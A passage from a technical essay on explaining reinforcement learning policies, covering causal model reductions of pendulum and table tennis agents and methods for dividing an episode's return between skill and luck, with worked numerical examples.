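This is a shift intervention. The agent still chooses Aₜ from what it observes, then observes the result of the nudge at the next step and can react to it. A do-intervention would override the choice. If an analyst set every action in an episode this way, the policy would have no influence, and the experiment would be about the environment alone.

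Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, gave a related reason for using shifts when they introduced the linear version of the method. Suppose X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and X₃ affects Y. If the analyst sets all three variables at once, the changes to X₁ and X₂ can't affect Y, because X₃ is fixed at its set value. If the analyst shifts them instead, each variable still responds to its causes, so the changes to X₁ and X₂ can still affect Y.

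The same chain shows why the method needs two maps. The first, τ, computes the summary cause Z from the variables of the detailed model. The second, ω, computes how far a given set of shifts moves Z. If each variable in the chain equals the one before it plus some noise, the solution (up to a scale factor) is

τ = (0, 0, 1) and ω = (1, 1, 1)

τ needs only X₃, because every influence on Y passes through it. ω gives all three variables the same weight, because adding one unit to any of them raises X₃ by one unit. For a general linear system X = AX + U + i, where A contains the direct effects, U the noise and i the shifts, solving for X gives X = (I − A)⁻¹(U + i). Z = τᵀX therefore moves by ωᵀi, with

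ωᵀ = τᵀ(I − A)⁻¹

τ identifies which of an agent's states and actions lead to a high or low score, and ω predicts how small changes to the actions would affect the score.

The linear version did well on two systems from physics. In the first, a ball starts in the left of two valleys and friction stops it in one of them. The researchers shifted the ball's velocity at every step and chose the final valley as the target. The learned maps gave most weight to the ball's position and velocity around the time it either crosses the hump or doesn't, even though its last position would predict the final valley almost perfectly. In the second, four masses joined by springs move freely, and the target is the speed of their centre of mass in a diagonal direction. The method found two causes, the horizontal and vertical motion of the whole system, and weighted the shifts to each mass in proportion to its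 weight, as Newtonian mechanics requires.

### One cause for a whole episode

To explain a policy, Kekić and colleagues drew 100,000 random sequences of shifts and ran 100 episodes with each, 10 million in all. Each set of 100 episodes uses the same shifts, while the other chance events vary. The shifts must be large enough for their effect to be distinguishable from chance, but small enough that the agent still behaves like the one being explained. The researchers chose the size beyond which the reward begins to fall markedly.

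The small model has two equations. For a sequence of shifts i,

Z = W₁ + ω(i)

Y = αZ + β + W₀

where W₀ and W₁ are independent Gaussian noise and α and β are learned constants. The shifts enter only the first equation, so the model has to explain every change in Y through Z.

There are now two ways to find out what a sequence of shifts does. One is to apply the shifts in the simulator, run the episodes, and compute Z from the recorded states and actions with τ. The other is to leave the simulator alone and move Z by ω(i) in the small model. If both give the same joint distribution of Y and Z, the small model is consistent with the detailed one. The consistency loss measures how far apart they are:

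L = average over i of KL( P_simulator(Y, Z | i) ‖ P_small(Y, Z | ω(i)) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Training adjusts τ, ω and the small model's constants together to reduce L. Because L is an average, the result can still be poor for unusual sequences of shifts.

The program computes the divergence as if the simulator's distribution were Gaussian, so it compares only means, variances and covariances. This is harmless for linear maps of Gaussian variables, but a flexible nonlinear τ can match these quantities with a Z whose distribution has several separate peaks, so that Z no longer has a simple interpretation. The researchers therefore add a normality term, which rescales Z to mean 0 and variance 1 and measures the area between its cumulative distribution and that of a standard normal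 variable. In tests on small artificial systems, this term helped a lot when the shifts were weak compared with the system's own noise and made little difference otherwise.

A nonlinear map could still be impossible to read. For the two control tasks, τ is a sum of bell curves:

τ(X) = Σ over j, t, k of wⱼₜₖ × exp( −(xⱼₜ − μⱼₖ)² / 2σⱼ² )

xⱼₜ is the value of feature j (such as an angle) at time t, and the centres μⱼₖ are spread evenly over that feature's range. Only the weights w are learned. The result can be drawn as one heat map per feature, with time on the horizontal axis and the feature's value on the vertical axis. The colour shows whether that value at that time raises or lowers Z. ω has the same form, with the shifts in place of the features.

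The heat maps are easy to read because the contributions add up, but this means they cannot show how the contributions interact. One map can show that an early swing is bad and another that a distant ball is bad, but no map can show that an early swing is bad only for distant balls.

### When is the summary unique?

An explanation loses much of its value if a different one would fit equally well. Kekić and colleagues prove that under certain conditions only one consistent summary exists, apart from the scale and zero point of Z. The conditions are:

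- Every variable in the detailed model is a function of other variables plus noise, and the shifts add to it in the same way.
- The variables that define Y don't affect the candidate causes, and the two groups have independent noise.
- The noise in the causes has a density whose Fourier transform is never zero. Gaussian noise satisfies this.
- Z has some effect on Y, and a summary exists that is exactly consistent for all possible shifts of the candidate causes.

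The proof assumes that two maps, τ and τ′, are both exact, so their difference must average to zero under every shift of the noise. Shifting the noise shifts its density, which means the convolution of the density with the difference is zero everywhere. A Fourier transform turns this convolution into a product. Since the transform of the noise density is never zero, the transform of the difference must be zero, and τ and τ′ are the same.

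A second theorem describes a class of systems in which an exact summary exists. In these systems, the noise is Gaussian and the target depends linearly on the noise and shifts entering the causes. The researchers tested their program on ten random systems from this class, each with nine causes and one target. They used large neural networks for τ and ω instead of bell curves, since the maps didn't need to be interpretable. The loss fell almost to zero and the learned maps matched the known solutions, which is good evidence that the training procedure works when the theorem's assumptions hold.

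The uniqueness guarantees do not hold for the pendulum or the table tennis robot. The candidate causes include both states and actions, but only the actions receive shifts. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* reports that even the linear version loses uniqueness when some candidate causes are never shifted. This could happen with a pendulum because its angle at one moment follows almost exactly from its angle and speed a moment earlier. τ could move weight between the earlier and later values and fit about as well. Kekić and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover a limited class of models. They also conjecture that infinitely many maps can bring the loss to zero if the shifts do not cover their full possible range. Each pattern in a heat map therefore needs a separate check against the agent's episodes.

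### Two pendulum policies

The pendulum task is a standard exercise in control. A motor has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, but it is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent must build up momentum. With θ the angle from upright and u the torque, the reward at each step is

−θ² − 0.1 × (angular velocity)² − 0.001 × u²

An episode lasts 200 steps. The researchers shifted the torque during the first 75 and defined Y as the sum of the rewards over the remaining 125.

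The heat maps for the first policy, A, separated two groups of episodes. Pendulums that start on the right and swing clockwise score better than those that start on the left and swing counterclockwise. In their slides for the April 2026 conference, Kekić and colleagues report average scores of −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04. The gap of 2.37 is about 40 times its own standard error, so chance in the sampled episodes can't explain it.

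The linear method did not capture this pattern. It gives each feature a single weight at each time, so it can express that a larger angle is better or worse, but not that upright is best and leaning either way is bad.

Policy B has a different weakness. Its ω map indicates that more negative torque would raise the score, particularly towards the end of the disturbed period. The recorded episodes fit this, as the policy does not reliably hold the pendulum upright. It lets the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then applies positive torque to swing it through a full rotation back to the top. A little negative torque at the top would have prevented the fall. The linear method led to the same conclusion here because a single weight can express a shift in one direction.

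### Two routes from a nudge to the score

The effect of shifting an action depends on the environment as well as the policy. The shift changes the next state, which affects later states both through the physics and through the policy, because the policy responds to the new state with a different action.

A one-dimensional example makes the problem plain. Let the state be a single number s that the agent should keep at zero, with

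sₜ₊₁ = g × sₜ + aₜ and aₜ = −k × sₜ

The number g describes the environment and k the policy. After a nudge of one unit, the state is off by 1 at the next step, then by g − k, then by (g − k)², and so on. Consider two pairs:

| | g | k | g − k | Total of −s² after the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiving environment, weak policy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.33 |
| Unstable environment, strong policy | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.33 |

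Without any correction, the error would stay at 1 in the first environment and grow by half at every step in the second. The first policy corrects half as strongly as the second, but the nudge lowers both agents' scores by the same amount. We could tell the two cases apart from the recorded actions, but not from the change in score.

The direction of an effect can be more informative than its size. Adding a fixed shift to a policy's actions creates a new policy. If the new policy earns a higher average Y in the same environment, with Y defined the same way, the original policy could be improved. Policy B's ω map predicts that extra negative torque would bring such an improvement, and running policy B with that torque added would test this. If the score rises, the original shortfall is due to the policy, however much the physics contributed to carrying the torque's effect forward.

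The finding about policy A is different because it compares starting positions. One position could be harder than another for every policy, but the symmetry of the task rules this out.

### A mirror image as a second policy

If a film of the pendulum were flipped left to right, the angle, velocity and torque would all change sign. The flipped motion would still follow the same physics, because gravity pulls equally on both sides and the motor is equally strong in both directions. The reward would stay the same because it depends only on their squares. Episodes start at a uniformly random angle, so the starts on the left mirror those on the right.

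Now take policy A and build its mirror image, A′. In any state, A′ applies the opposite of the torque that A would apply in the mirrored state:

A′(θ, velocity) = −A(−θ, −velocity)

Every episode of A′ from the left is a flipped episode of A from the right, with the same rewards. We therefore know without running A′ that it must average −28.01 from the left, where A averages −30.38. The motor, the physics and the definition of Y are identical, so the gap of 2.37 comes from the policy. Like agent B in the grass-sand maze, A′ is a second agent that does better in the same situation.

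A combined policy could use A for starts on the right and A′ for starts on the left, and would lose about 28 from either side. Unlike A, it would need to store its starting side. It might be simpler to train the network on mirrored copies of its experience. Nothing in the task favours either side, so the bias presumably arose by chance during training, and another run might do worse on the right.

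The argument covers only the difference between the sides, not how much of the other 28 points lost is due to the policy. Some of that loss may be unavoidable because the motor is weak, and some may come from poor balancing on both sides. Comparing policy A with a near-optimal controller in the same simulator would show how much comes from each.

For policy B, symmetry gives a second reason to attribute the consistent preference for negative torque to the policy. If the policy responded to mirrored states with mirrored actions, torque shifts of +0.1 and −0.1 at the same step would have equal effects on the average score. The preference can therefore arise only if the policy treats the two sides differently.

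### The balls the robot misses

The table tennis robot has no such symmetry. It is a simulated arm with four joints, each driven by a pair of air-filled artificial muscles that pull against each other. A ball gun launches balls at it, and the arm should return them to the centre of the opponent's side. The policy changes the pressures in the eight muscles. If the racket touches the ball, the reward depends on the distance d between the landing point and the target:

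reward = 1 − (d / 3)^(3/4), but never less than −0.2

If the racket misses, the reward is minus the smallest distance between ball and racket during the episode. The agent receives no other reward, so Y measures the quality of one stroke.

The heat map for the joint that swings the arm shows that episodes go well when the arm swings back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives, and badly when it swings forward too early. Other maps show that balls are harder to return when they are far towards the outside edge of the table or bounce near the net, far from the robot. The linear method showed that the moments just before and during contact matter most, but not which positions at those moments were good or bad.

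To check the maps, the researchers plotted where 400 missed balls had passed relative to the racket. More passed above it than below, and more on the outer side than the inner. A ball that bounces near the net has longer to rise before it reaches the robot, so both tendencies agree with the maps. In the maps for two other joints, a high, extended racket is also associated with success, and a low racket close to the base with failure.

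The plot shows the direction of the racket's error, and that the racket usually fell short. It does not give a miss rate for each kind of ball, which would require the researchers to also count the balls the robot hit. If most balls arrived on the outer side, most misses could occur there even if those balls were no harder to hit than the rest.

Episode length also calls for caution. An episode ends when the racket hits the ball, usually between steps 90 and 100, but runs to about step 130 after a miss. The program fills the remaining steps up to 150 with zeros. Recorded values after step 100 therefore indicate a miss, and τ could use them to identify the outcome without capturing its cause. Patterns before contact, such as the early swing, don't have this problem. The pendulum study avoids it by counting only rewards that come after the disturbed steps.

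### Is it the arm or the policy?

*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes the method's findings as patterns, biases and failure modes "in trained RL policies". That description is justified for the two pendulum policies. For the table tennis robot, it is plausible for the early swing but unproven for the hard balls.

The arm swings later in other episodes, so it can delay its swing. Because the policy controls the timing, an early swing looks like a mistake. But the muscles respond to pressure changes with some delay, and the ball's arrival time varies. Shifting the muscle pressures so that the same arm swings later at the same ball would show whether the timing itself caused the loss of the point.

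The robot cannot change the ball's flight before contact, so the action shifts contribute nothing to this part of the map, which relies on the natural variation between balls. Because the ball gun operates independently of the arm, there is no hidden common cause, and comparing near and far balls works like a randomised experiment. The results describe this arm and this policy together.

In *Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch using Muscular Robots*, Büchler, Guist and colleagues (2020) built the physical system that the simulation copies. Even with the ball gun's settings fixed, the balls within the robot's reach varied by around 40 cm sideways and 50 cm in height. When a ball comes far from the racket, the arm has to accelerate hard to meet it in time, and they describe a robot's maximum acceleration as an upper limit on its skill at such tasks. The robot may therefore miss because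 the ball requires more acceleration than the arm can produce, whatever the policy, or because the policy reacts too late to a ball that the arm could reach.

The slides by Kekić and colleagues show the same two case studies and no experiment that separates these explanations. The most direct experiment would be to run a second policy with the same arm and balls. If it returns the far balls, the arm can reach them and the first policy caused the misses. If it misses them too, the result would be harder to interpret, because several policies trained by the same algorithm might share a weakness, for example if far balls were rare in training. To attribute the misses to the arm, one would want to search directly for muscle pressures that return a particular ball from the same starting posture, and find none.

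An analyst could also keep the policy and change the dynamics, for instance by slowing the balls down or strengthening the muscles. If the robot then returned the far balls, its original failures would depend on ball speed or arm strength. The policy could still be at fault, since a better one might return those balls without the change. A continued failure would be even less informative, because with stronger muscles the same pressure change moves the arm further than it did in training, and the policy may swing the arm wildly even when the ball is within reach.

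An experiment with a new physical arm comes close to this test. In *Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons*, Guist, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built an arm with less friction and trained it to smash table tennis balls, using the same learning set-up and algorithm settings as for the old arm. The balls flew twice as fast as with the old arm and landed more precisely. The hardware clearly matters, but the researchers trained a new policy for the new arm. Lower friction also made the arm's movements more regular and easier to control, so part of the gain may come from a better policy that was hard to learn on the old arm. To measure the rest, the researchers would need to run the old policy on the new arm.

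### A different score for the same strokes

The findings also depend on Y. Büchler and colleagues used two rewards for table tennis. The first, for returning the ball, depends on where it lands, as in the simulation. The second, for smashing, multiplies the same quantity by the ball's greatest speed after contact. On average, their robot returned balls at 5 metres per second and smashed them at 12. Take two invented strokes at these speeds and score them both ways:

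| Stroke | Distance from target | Speed | Return score | Smash score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.3 m | 5 m/s | 0.82 | 4.1 |
| Hard | 1.0 m | 12 m/s | 0.56 | 6.7 |

The careful stroke scores higher on the first measure, and the hard stroke scores higher on the second. If fast strokes tend to begin with a particular arm movement, the heat map could switch from showing that movement as harmful to showing it as helpful when the analyst changes Y, even though the policy, the arm and the balls stay the same.

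This test doesn't require retraining the robot, because the analyst can compute the new score from the recorded episodes and fit the maps again. It could also help explain why the far balls are hard. Under a score that records only whether the racket touched the ball, they might turn out to be no harder than the others. The robot would then be reaching them but sending them to the wrong place, and the arm's reach would no longer be the likely explanation. If they remained hard, the analyst would still have to search for suitable muscle pressures to tell whether the arm or the policy was responsible.

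For the pendulum, the choice of Y affects how large the fault appears. The published averages seem to leave out the first 75 steps, as Y does. A pendulum held out sideways loses about 2.5 points per step, so the total for a full episode starting there would pass −30 after about a dozen steps. A policy that swings up slowly from one side and then balances well could look almost unbiased under Y but clearly biased under the total over all 200 steps. The mirror argument works for either total, and for any other score that treats left and right alike. It would fail for a score that penalised clockwise torque more, because A′ starting from the left would no longer score the same as A starting from the right.

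## Skill and luck: dividing a return between an agent's choices and chance

The ball gun gives the table tennis robot easy balls in some episodes and hard ones in others, so a good score may be due more to an easy ball than to a good stroke. To judge a single episode, an analyst would like to divide its return into a part due to the agent's choices and a part due to chance. Researchers have mostly studied this division as a way to train agents faster. They call the problem of working out which of an agent's many actions deserve credit for a reward that may arrive much later "credit assignment". Analysts can also use the same calculations to explain a failure.

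Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, begin with two people who each buy a lottery ticket. Only one wins, but every ticket has the same expected prize, so the winner did not choose better. Pan and Schölkopf turn this intuition into a formula that holds exactly for every episode.

### Chance as a second player

The formula uses two averages under a baseline policy π. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows π. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is positive when the action is better than what π does on average in that state.

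Suppose at first that nothing in the environment is random. An action then always leads to the same next state, and its advantage is

A(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If we multiply this by γᵗ and add it up over the episode, the rewards sum to the return G, and every value except V(s₀) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The return is therefore V(s₀) plus the discounted sum of the advantages.

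In a random environment, the advantage averages over all the states that could come next, but the episode contains only one of them. The difference is

B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = V(sₜ₊₁) − Σ over s′ of p(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) V(s′)

Adding γB to the advantage gives back rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), so the values cancel as before:

G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Pan and Schölkopf interpret B by treating nature as a second player that picks the next state after the agent acts, using the transition probabilities as its policy. B is then the advantage of nature's move. The first sum is the agent's skill, and the second is its luck.

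### A lost bet

Suppose an agent makes a single decision, to bet or to hold, with no discounting. Betting yields 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, while holding yields 2. The policy picks each half the time. In Pan and Schölkopf's formula, rewards depend only on the state and the action, so the bet's randomness has to come through the next state. We can let the bet lead to a state called "won" or "lost", where the agent's only action is to collect the reward.

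A bet is worth 3 on average, so the starting value is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5.

| Episode | Probability | Return | Starting value | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet and win | 0.15 | 10 | 2.5 | +0.5 | +7 |
| Bet and lose | 0.35 | 0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | −3 |
| Hold | 0.50 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The lost bet returns 0 = 2.5 + 0.5 − 3, a failure caused by bad luck (−3) despite positive skill (+0.5). Holding earns more than a lost bet but counts as negative skill, because betting earns more on average.

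When the baseline is the policy that produced the episodes, skill and luck are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the return. Here skill contributes 0.25 and luck 10.5, for a total of 10.75. Luck accounts for about 98% of the variance between episodes, so the returns alone would be little evidence of the quality of the agent's choices.

The division between skill and luck also depends on how the outcome is defined. If an on-time delivery counts as a return of 1, the delivery robot's return of 0 for a trip over a blocked bridge divides into 0 = 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.50 under the 10-minute limit and 0 = 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.50 under the 15-minute limit. The trip is the same and luck is −0.50 in both cases, but skill changes from +0.10 to −0.10 because the longer limit makes the bridge the worse choice.

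### A bad policy that shows no lack of skill

Suppose an agent always holds. Its starting value is 2, and holding has an advantage of zero because the agent never does anything else. The return in each episode is therefore 2 = 2 + 0 + 0. The agent earns 1 less per episode than it would by always betting, but the formula doesn't count this as a lack of skill, because the starting value already includes the loss.

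A deterministic policy measured against itself has zero skill in every episode. A policy that varies its choices can have positive or negative skill in one episode, but its average skill is zero because an advantage compares an action with the policy's own average.

A consistently harsh environment disappears from the luck term in the same way. If a bridge is blocked 90% of the time and the robot always takes it, its starting value is 0.1. The return from a failed trip then breaks down as 0 = 0.1 + 0 − 0.1, where the luck term is only −0.1 because failure was likely. To find out whether the policy or the dynamics keeps the starting value low, an analyst has to change one of them, as in the earlier experiments.

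For the policy, choosing another baseline does this. The derivation never used the fact that the agent follows π, so the formula holds for any episode and any baseline. With "always bet" as the baseline, the agent that always holds gets 2 = 3 − 1 + 0, and its fault now appears as a skill of −1. If the agent follows a policy μ, averaging the formula over its episodes gives

V of μ at s₀ = V of π at s₀ + average over μ's episodes of Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)

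Luck averages to zero, so average skill against a baseline equals the difference in expected return between the agent's policy and the baseline policy. This is the policy improvement lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002.

Changing the baseline also changes how much of the return is attributed to luck. Suppose a gate opens in half of all episodes, and an agent that walks through an open gate earns 10. The table divides the return from one episode in which the gate opens and the agent walks through.

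| What the baseline does at an open gate | Starting value | Luck | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always walks through | 5 | +5 | 0 |
| Walks through half the time | 2.5 | +2.5 | +5 |
| Never walks through | 0 | 0 | +10 |

An open gate is lucky only for someone who would use it. "Luck" therefore does not measure the environment on its own.

In a large task, nobody knows V, A or B in advance, so Pan and Schölkopf estimate them from recorded episodes by choosing the three functions whose sum best matches the observed returns. They require A to average zero under the baseline policy and B to average zero under the transition probabilities. They prove that these constraints make the answer unique if every possible transition has some chance of being recorded. The method also works on episodes generated by a different policy, even an unknown one.

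The constraint on B is hard to enforce because the transition probabilities are usually unknown. Pan and Schölkopf train a separate network that sorts transitions into a small number of types, and treat the types as nature's moves. They tested this on MinAtar, five simplified Atari games, training each agent for 10 million frames with 20 random seeds. In the deterministic games, leaving out the luck term made no difference, as the formula predicts. In the games with random events, agents trained with both terms scored highest, those without the luck term came next, and those with neither did worst. The scores are good evidence that estimating luck helps learning, but the experiments did not test whether the estimates for individual episodes are right.

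### What the agent learns afterwards

An advantage averages over everything that might have happened after an action, but an analyst sometimes has more information about what affected the outcome. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who joins a game of soccer with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal. A learning algorithm that compares the result with what Alice could have expected beforehand will reinforce her mistakes, because a win is better than she would expect with an average teammate. If the comparison takes Megan's ability into account, the win is roughly what one would expect, and Alice's actions get almost no credit.

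Their method learns to extract such information from the rest of the episode and subtracts the return expected in the light of it:

credit = G − V(s, Φ)

Here G is the return from that step on, and Φ is the hindsight information, which must be independent of the action, given the state. If Φ included the final score, for example, it would account for the whole result, and no action would get any credit. Mesnard and colleagues prove that when this condition holds, the credits still push the policy in the right direction on average, and their mean square is no larger than with the ordinary comparison.

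Now suppose the bet is on a horse, and everybody hears the result whether they bet or not. On a day when the horse loses, the policy earns 0 if it bets and 2 if it holds, or 1 on average, so a bet gets a credit of 0 − 1 = −1. On a day when the horse wins, the policy averages 6 and a bet gets a credit of +4. The average credit for betting is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, which equals the advantage of betting.

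So the lost bet has a skill of +0.5 and a hindsight credit of −1. The hindsight credit alone is no reason to change the policy, as with the ferry that would have reached the clinic in time on one particular day.

### Replaying an episode with other actions

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that earlier work of this kind used "counterfactual" to mean taking later information into account. Their method uses structural causal models and a simulator to replay a recorded episode with some of its actions replaced. It uses the Shapley value to divide the result among the actions.

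A coalition is a set of time steps. To evaluate one, the program starts from the recorded first state and goes through the episode step by step:

- At a step in the coalition, it draws an action from the baseline policy.
- At any other step, it reuses the recorded action if the replay is in the recorded state. Otherwise it draws one from the agent's own policy.
- If both state and action match the record, it reuses the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise it draws new ones.

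The value of coalition z is f(z) = Y − Y_z, where Y is the recorded return and Y_z is the return of the replay. An action's credit is its Shapley value under f. The credits sum to Y minus the return of a replay in which the baseline chooses every action.

A replay can leave the recorded path and later rejoin it. In a five-step example, the program replaces the actions at steps 2, 4 and 5. The replay diverges after step 2, happens to reach the recorded state at step 4, and diverges again.

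The lost bet involves only one action to replace. With the agent's own policy as the baseline, the agent bets again in half of the replays and gets the recorded loss, a return of 0. In the other half, it holds and earns 2. The average return is 1, so the bet gets a credit of 0 − 1 = −1, the same as it did in hindsight.

An episode of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) coalitions, so the program has to sample them. Li and colleagues show that one replay can update the estimates for all actions at once, with different weights. They sample mostly very small and very large coalitions, which have the largest weights. When training an agent, they sometimes use a single coalition per episode. That can be enough because training averages over many episodes, but an analyst explaining one failure would need far more replays.

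### Credit compared with whom?

During training, the baseline is the agent's own policy. As before, if the policy always picks the same action in a state, that action gets no credit or blame, because replacing it with the policy's choice changes nothing. The baseline could instead be a policy that acts at random or a fixed reference policy.

Li and colleagues show how much depends on this choice using DoorKey, a 5 × 5 grid where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They estimated the credits for one optimal 13-step episode from 4,096 sampled coalitions, repeating the calculation with 20 random seeds.

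When the baseline is a random agent, all the steps get similar credit because nearly every step is necessary and a random agent is unlikely to get any of them right. If an episode needed 13 actions and the random agent could get none of them right, each would get exactly one thirteenth of the return. Steps after the agent opens the door get somewhat less credit because a random agent already close to the goal sometimes reaches it by chance.

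The other baseline follows the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls. It takes the right steps once the door is open, so the steps after the door get almost no credit. The credit goes in equal shares to picking up the key, opening the door and the steps in the first room that this baseline would not take. Picking up the key brings no reward of its own, but under both baselines it gets about as much credit as opening the door five steps later.

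The agent's actions and the maze are the same in both calculations. An engineer who wants to know what a navigation program still lacks should use the second baseline, because with the first, the program gets credit for walking to the goal, which it can already do.

### The SkillLuck task

Li and colleagues designed a task called SkillLuck to test whether better credit assignment leads to better learning. An agent chooses between two actions at each of 100 steps. The first action takes it to a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, one final action earns 1 and the other earns 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides whether the agent gets a reward, whatever it does. The actions between the first and last have no effect. The best policy chooses the skill branch and then the right final action, which earns about twice as much on average as the luck branch.

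Every reward also includes random noise with standard deviation σ. Over 100 steps, with the paper's discount factor of 0.999, even σ = 3 gives the return a standard deviation of about 29, while the returns from the best play on the two branches differ on average by only about 0.45. Someone comparing raw returns would need roughly 30,000 episodes on each branch before the difference reached two standard errors, but the agents had only 3,000 episodes in total.

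The method, φ-PPO, replaces the original rewards with the credits in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm. It also stores episodes and revisits the parts where actions had large credits more often. Li and colleagues compared it with ordinary PPO, REINFORCE (an older and simpler algorithm) and eight earlier credit assignment methods, including the one by Mesnard and colleagues, using 50 seeds per condition. A run succeeded if the policy gave the best actions a probability above 0.9, wherever they mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

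Without noise, several other methods matched or beat φ-PPO. Li and colleagues attribute its slight shortfall to sampling only one coalition per episode, which adds error to a task that otherwise has little. At σ = 3, φ-PPO did better than all the other methods, and PPO and REINFORCE both failed. The charts in Li and colleagues' technical report cover noise levels up to 100, but they interpret only the results at 0 and 3.

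The extra replay doubles the simulation needed for each episode, but Li and colleagues report that φ-PPO made up for this by needing at most a quarter as many episodes. In another task, Combinatorial Lock, an agent must make up to 25 correct choices in a row and can take a smaller reward at any point. There the method used 16 coalitions per episode, and it needed fewer episodes than competing methods but not less simulation overall. Its success also dropped without the selective replay of stored episodes.

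### One failure, three counterfactuals

Before using such credits to explain a failure, an analyst has to decide what "the same chance events" means when the agent takes a different action. Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning tasks as Markov decision processes, which specify the states, actions, rewards and probability of each next state, but not how the chance events behind one action relate to those behind another.

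Suppose an agent has two actions, each of which succeeds half the time. It takes one and fails. Would the other have succeeded?

| How chance affects the two actions | Example | Would the other action have succeeded? | Credit compared with the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Paying for the same raffle ticket by cash or card | No | 0 |
| Opposed | Calling heads or tails | Yes | −1 |
| Independent | Playing one of two slot machines | With probability 0.5 | −0.5 |

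All three cases have the same transition probabilities, so, as *Counterfactual World Models* showed, no number of recorded episodes can distinguish them. Whether the failure was unavoidable, certainly avoidable or avoidable half the time therefore depends on something the decision process leaves out.

The ambiguity is smaller when the actions differ more. If the action taken succeeds with probability p and the alternative with probability q, the chance that the alternative would have rescued a failed episode lies between

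max(0, (q − p) / (1 − p)) and min(1, q / (1 − p))

For p = q = 0.5, this range runs from 0 to 1. For p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, it runs only from 0.89 to 1, so the failure was very probably avoidable under any model of the noise. The lost bet is unambiguous because holding always yields 2.

Pan and Schölkopf's formula avoids the problem because it uses only the policy, the rewards and the transition probabilities, so all three cases give the same skill and luck. With a policy that picks each action half the time, the failed episode's return of 0 is the sum of an expected return of 0.5, skill of 0 and luck of −0.5. Li and colleagues object that advantages cannot capture what would have happened in a specific episode. That is true, and it is also why advantages need no assumption about how the noise behind different actions is related.

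### The independence assumption

Li and colleagues choose the third row of the table, assuming that what would follow one combination of state and action is independent of what would follow another. Their program therefore draws new results whenever the replay departs from the record. They write that the assumption "does not constrain the MDP, only its SCM representation", meaning that for any Markov decision process, one can build a structural causal model with independent noise and the same optimal policy.

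This is a reasonable defence for training, since the best policy depends only on the probabilities, but the choice of representation can change the explanation of a failure. Suppose the delivery robot's bridge has two lanes and a blockage always closes both. The robot takes the left lane and gets stuck. Under the independence assumption, a replay in the right lane succeeds half the time, so the choice of lane appears partly to blame, even though the right lane was closed too.

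A simulator with a fixed random seed gives a definite answer, but that answer may be wrong. If the new action makes the program draw one extra random number, all later draws may shift, and the replay then changes events that the action could not have affected. A programmer can avoid this by giving each source of chance, such as the bridge or the weather, its own stream of random numbers.

### Zero credit every time, or on average?

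The last action on the luck branch is a good test because it does not affect the probability of success. Li and colleagues state that it should get zero credit and that their method gives it zero.

This example uses the version of the task in which the luck branch gives its reward at the last step, without noise or discounting. The agent picks every action at random. The actions in the middle get no credit, so only the first and last matter. In this episode, the agent goes to the luck branch and receives a reward of 1. When the program replaces the last action, half of its draws repeat the recorded action and keep the reward of 1. The other half lead to a new coin toss with an average reward of 0.5. The replays average 0.75, so f = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

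Replacing only the first action also gives f = 0.25. Replacing both gives 0.375, since half the replays stay on the luck branch and average 0.75, and half go to the skill branch and average 0.5. The last action's credit is therefore

½ × 0.25 + ½ × (0.375 − 0.25) = 0.1875

After a lucky win, the program credits an action that had no effect on the odds. After a loss on the same branch, it gives the action −0.1875. The table compares these credits with the advantages.

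| Episode | Advantage, first action | Advantage, last action | Luck | Shapley credit, first action | Shapley credit, last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right last action | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| Luck branch, reward 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.1875 | +0.1875 |
| Luck branch, reward 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 |

The last action on the luck branch therefore gets zero credit only on average. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' theorem that actions that are not causes get no credit, because they define an action as a cause if changing it would change the outcome for some setting of the noise. With independent noise, each possible last action has its own coin toss, and the tosses may land differently, so the last action is a cause. If both possible last actions shared one coin toss, the last action would get exactly zero credit in every episode, and the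 first would get +0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss.

The training version of SkillLuck gives the luck reward at step 2, which moves the problem from the last action to the second. Without noise, the last action now comes too late to affect anything and always gets zero credit. But replacing the second action triggers a new coin toss, so that action gets the credit or blame.

While the agent still picks its last action at random, the two branches are worth the same on average, so the first action, which chooses between them, has an advantage of zero. Li and colleagues want the first action to get more credit on the skill branch, because it made the right last action matter. Their method does this on average, giving the first action 0.125 after a skilful win and an average of 0 on the luck branch. But it gives the first action 0.1875 after a lucky win, more than after a skilful one.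 Advantages separate skill from luck better in a single episode of this task, because they attribute the whole surplus of 0.5 to the last action in the first row and to luck in the second.

### Does the noise cancel?

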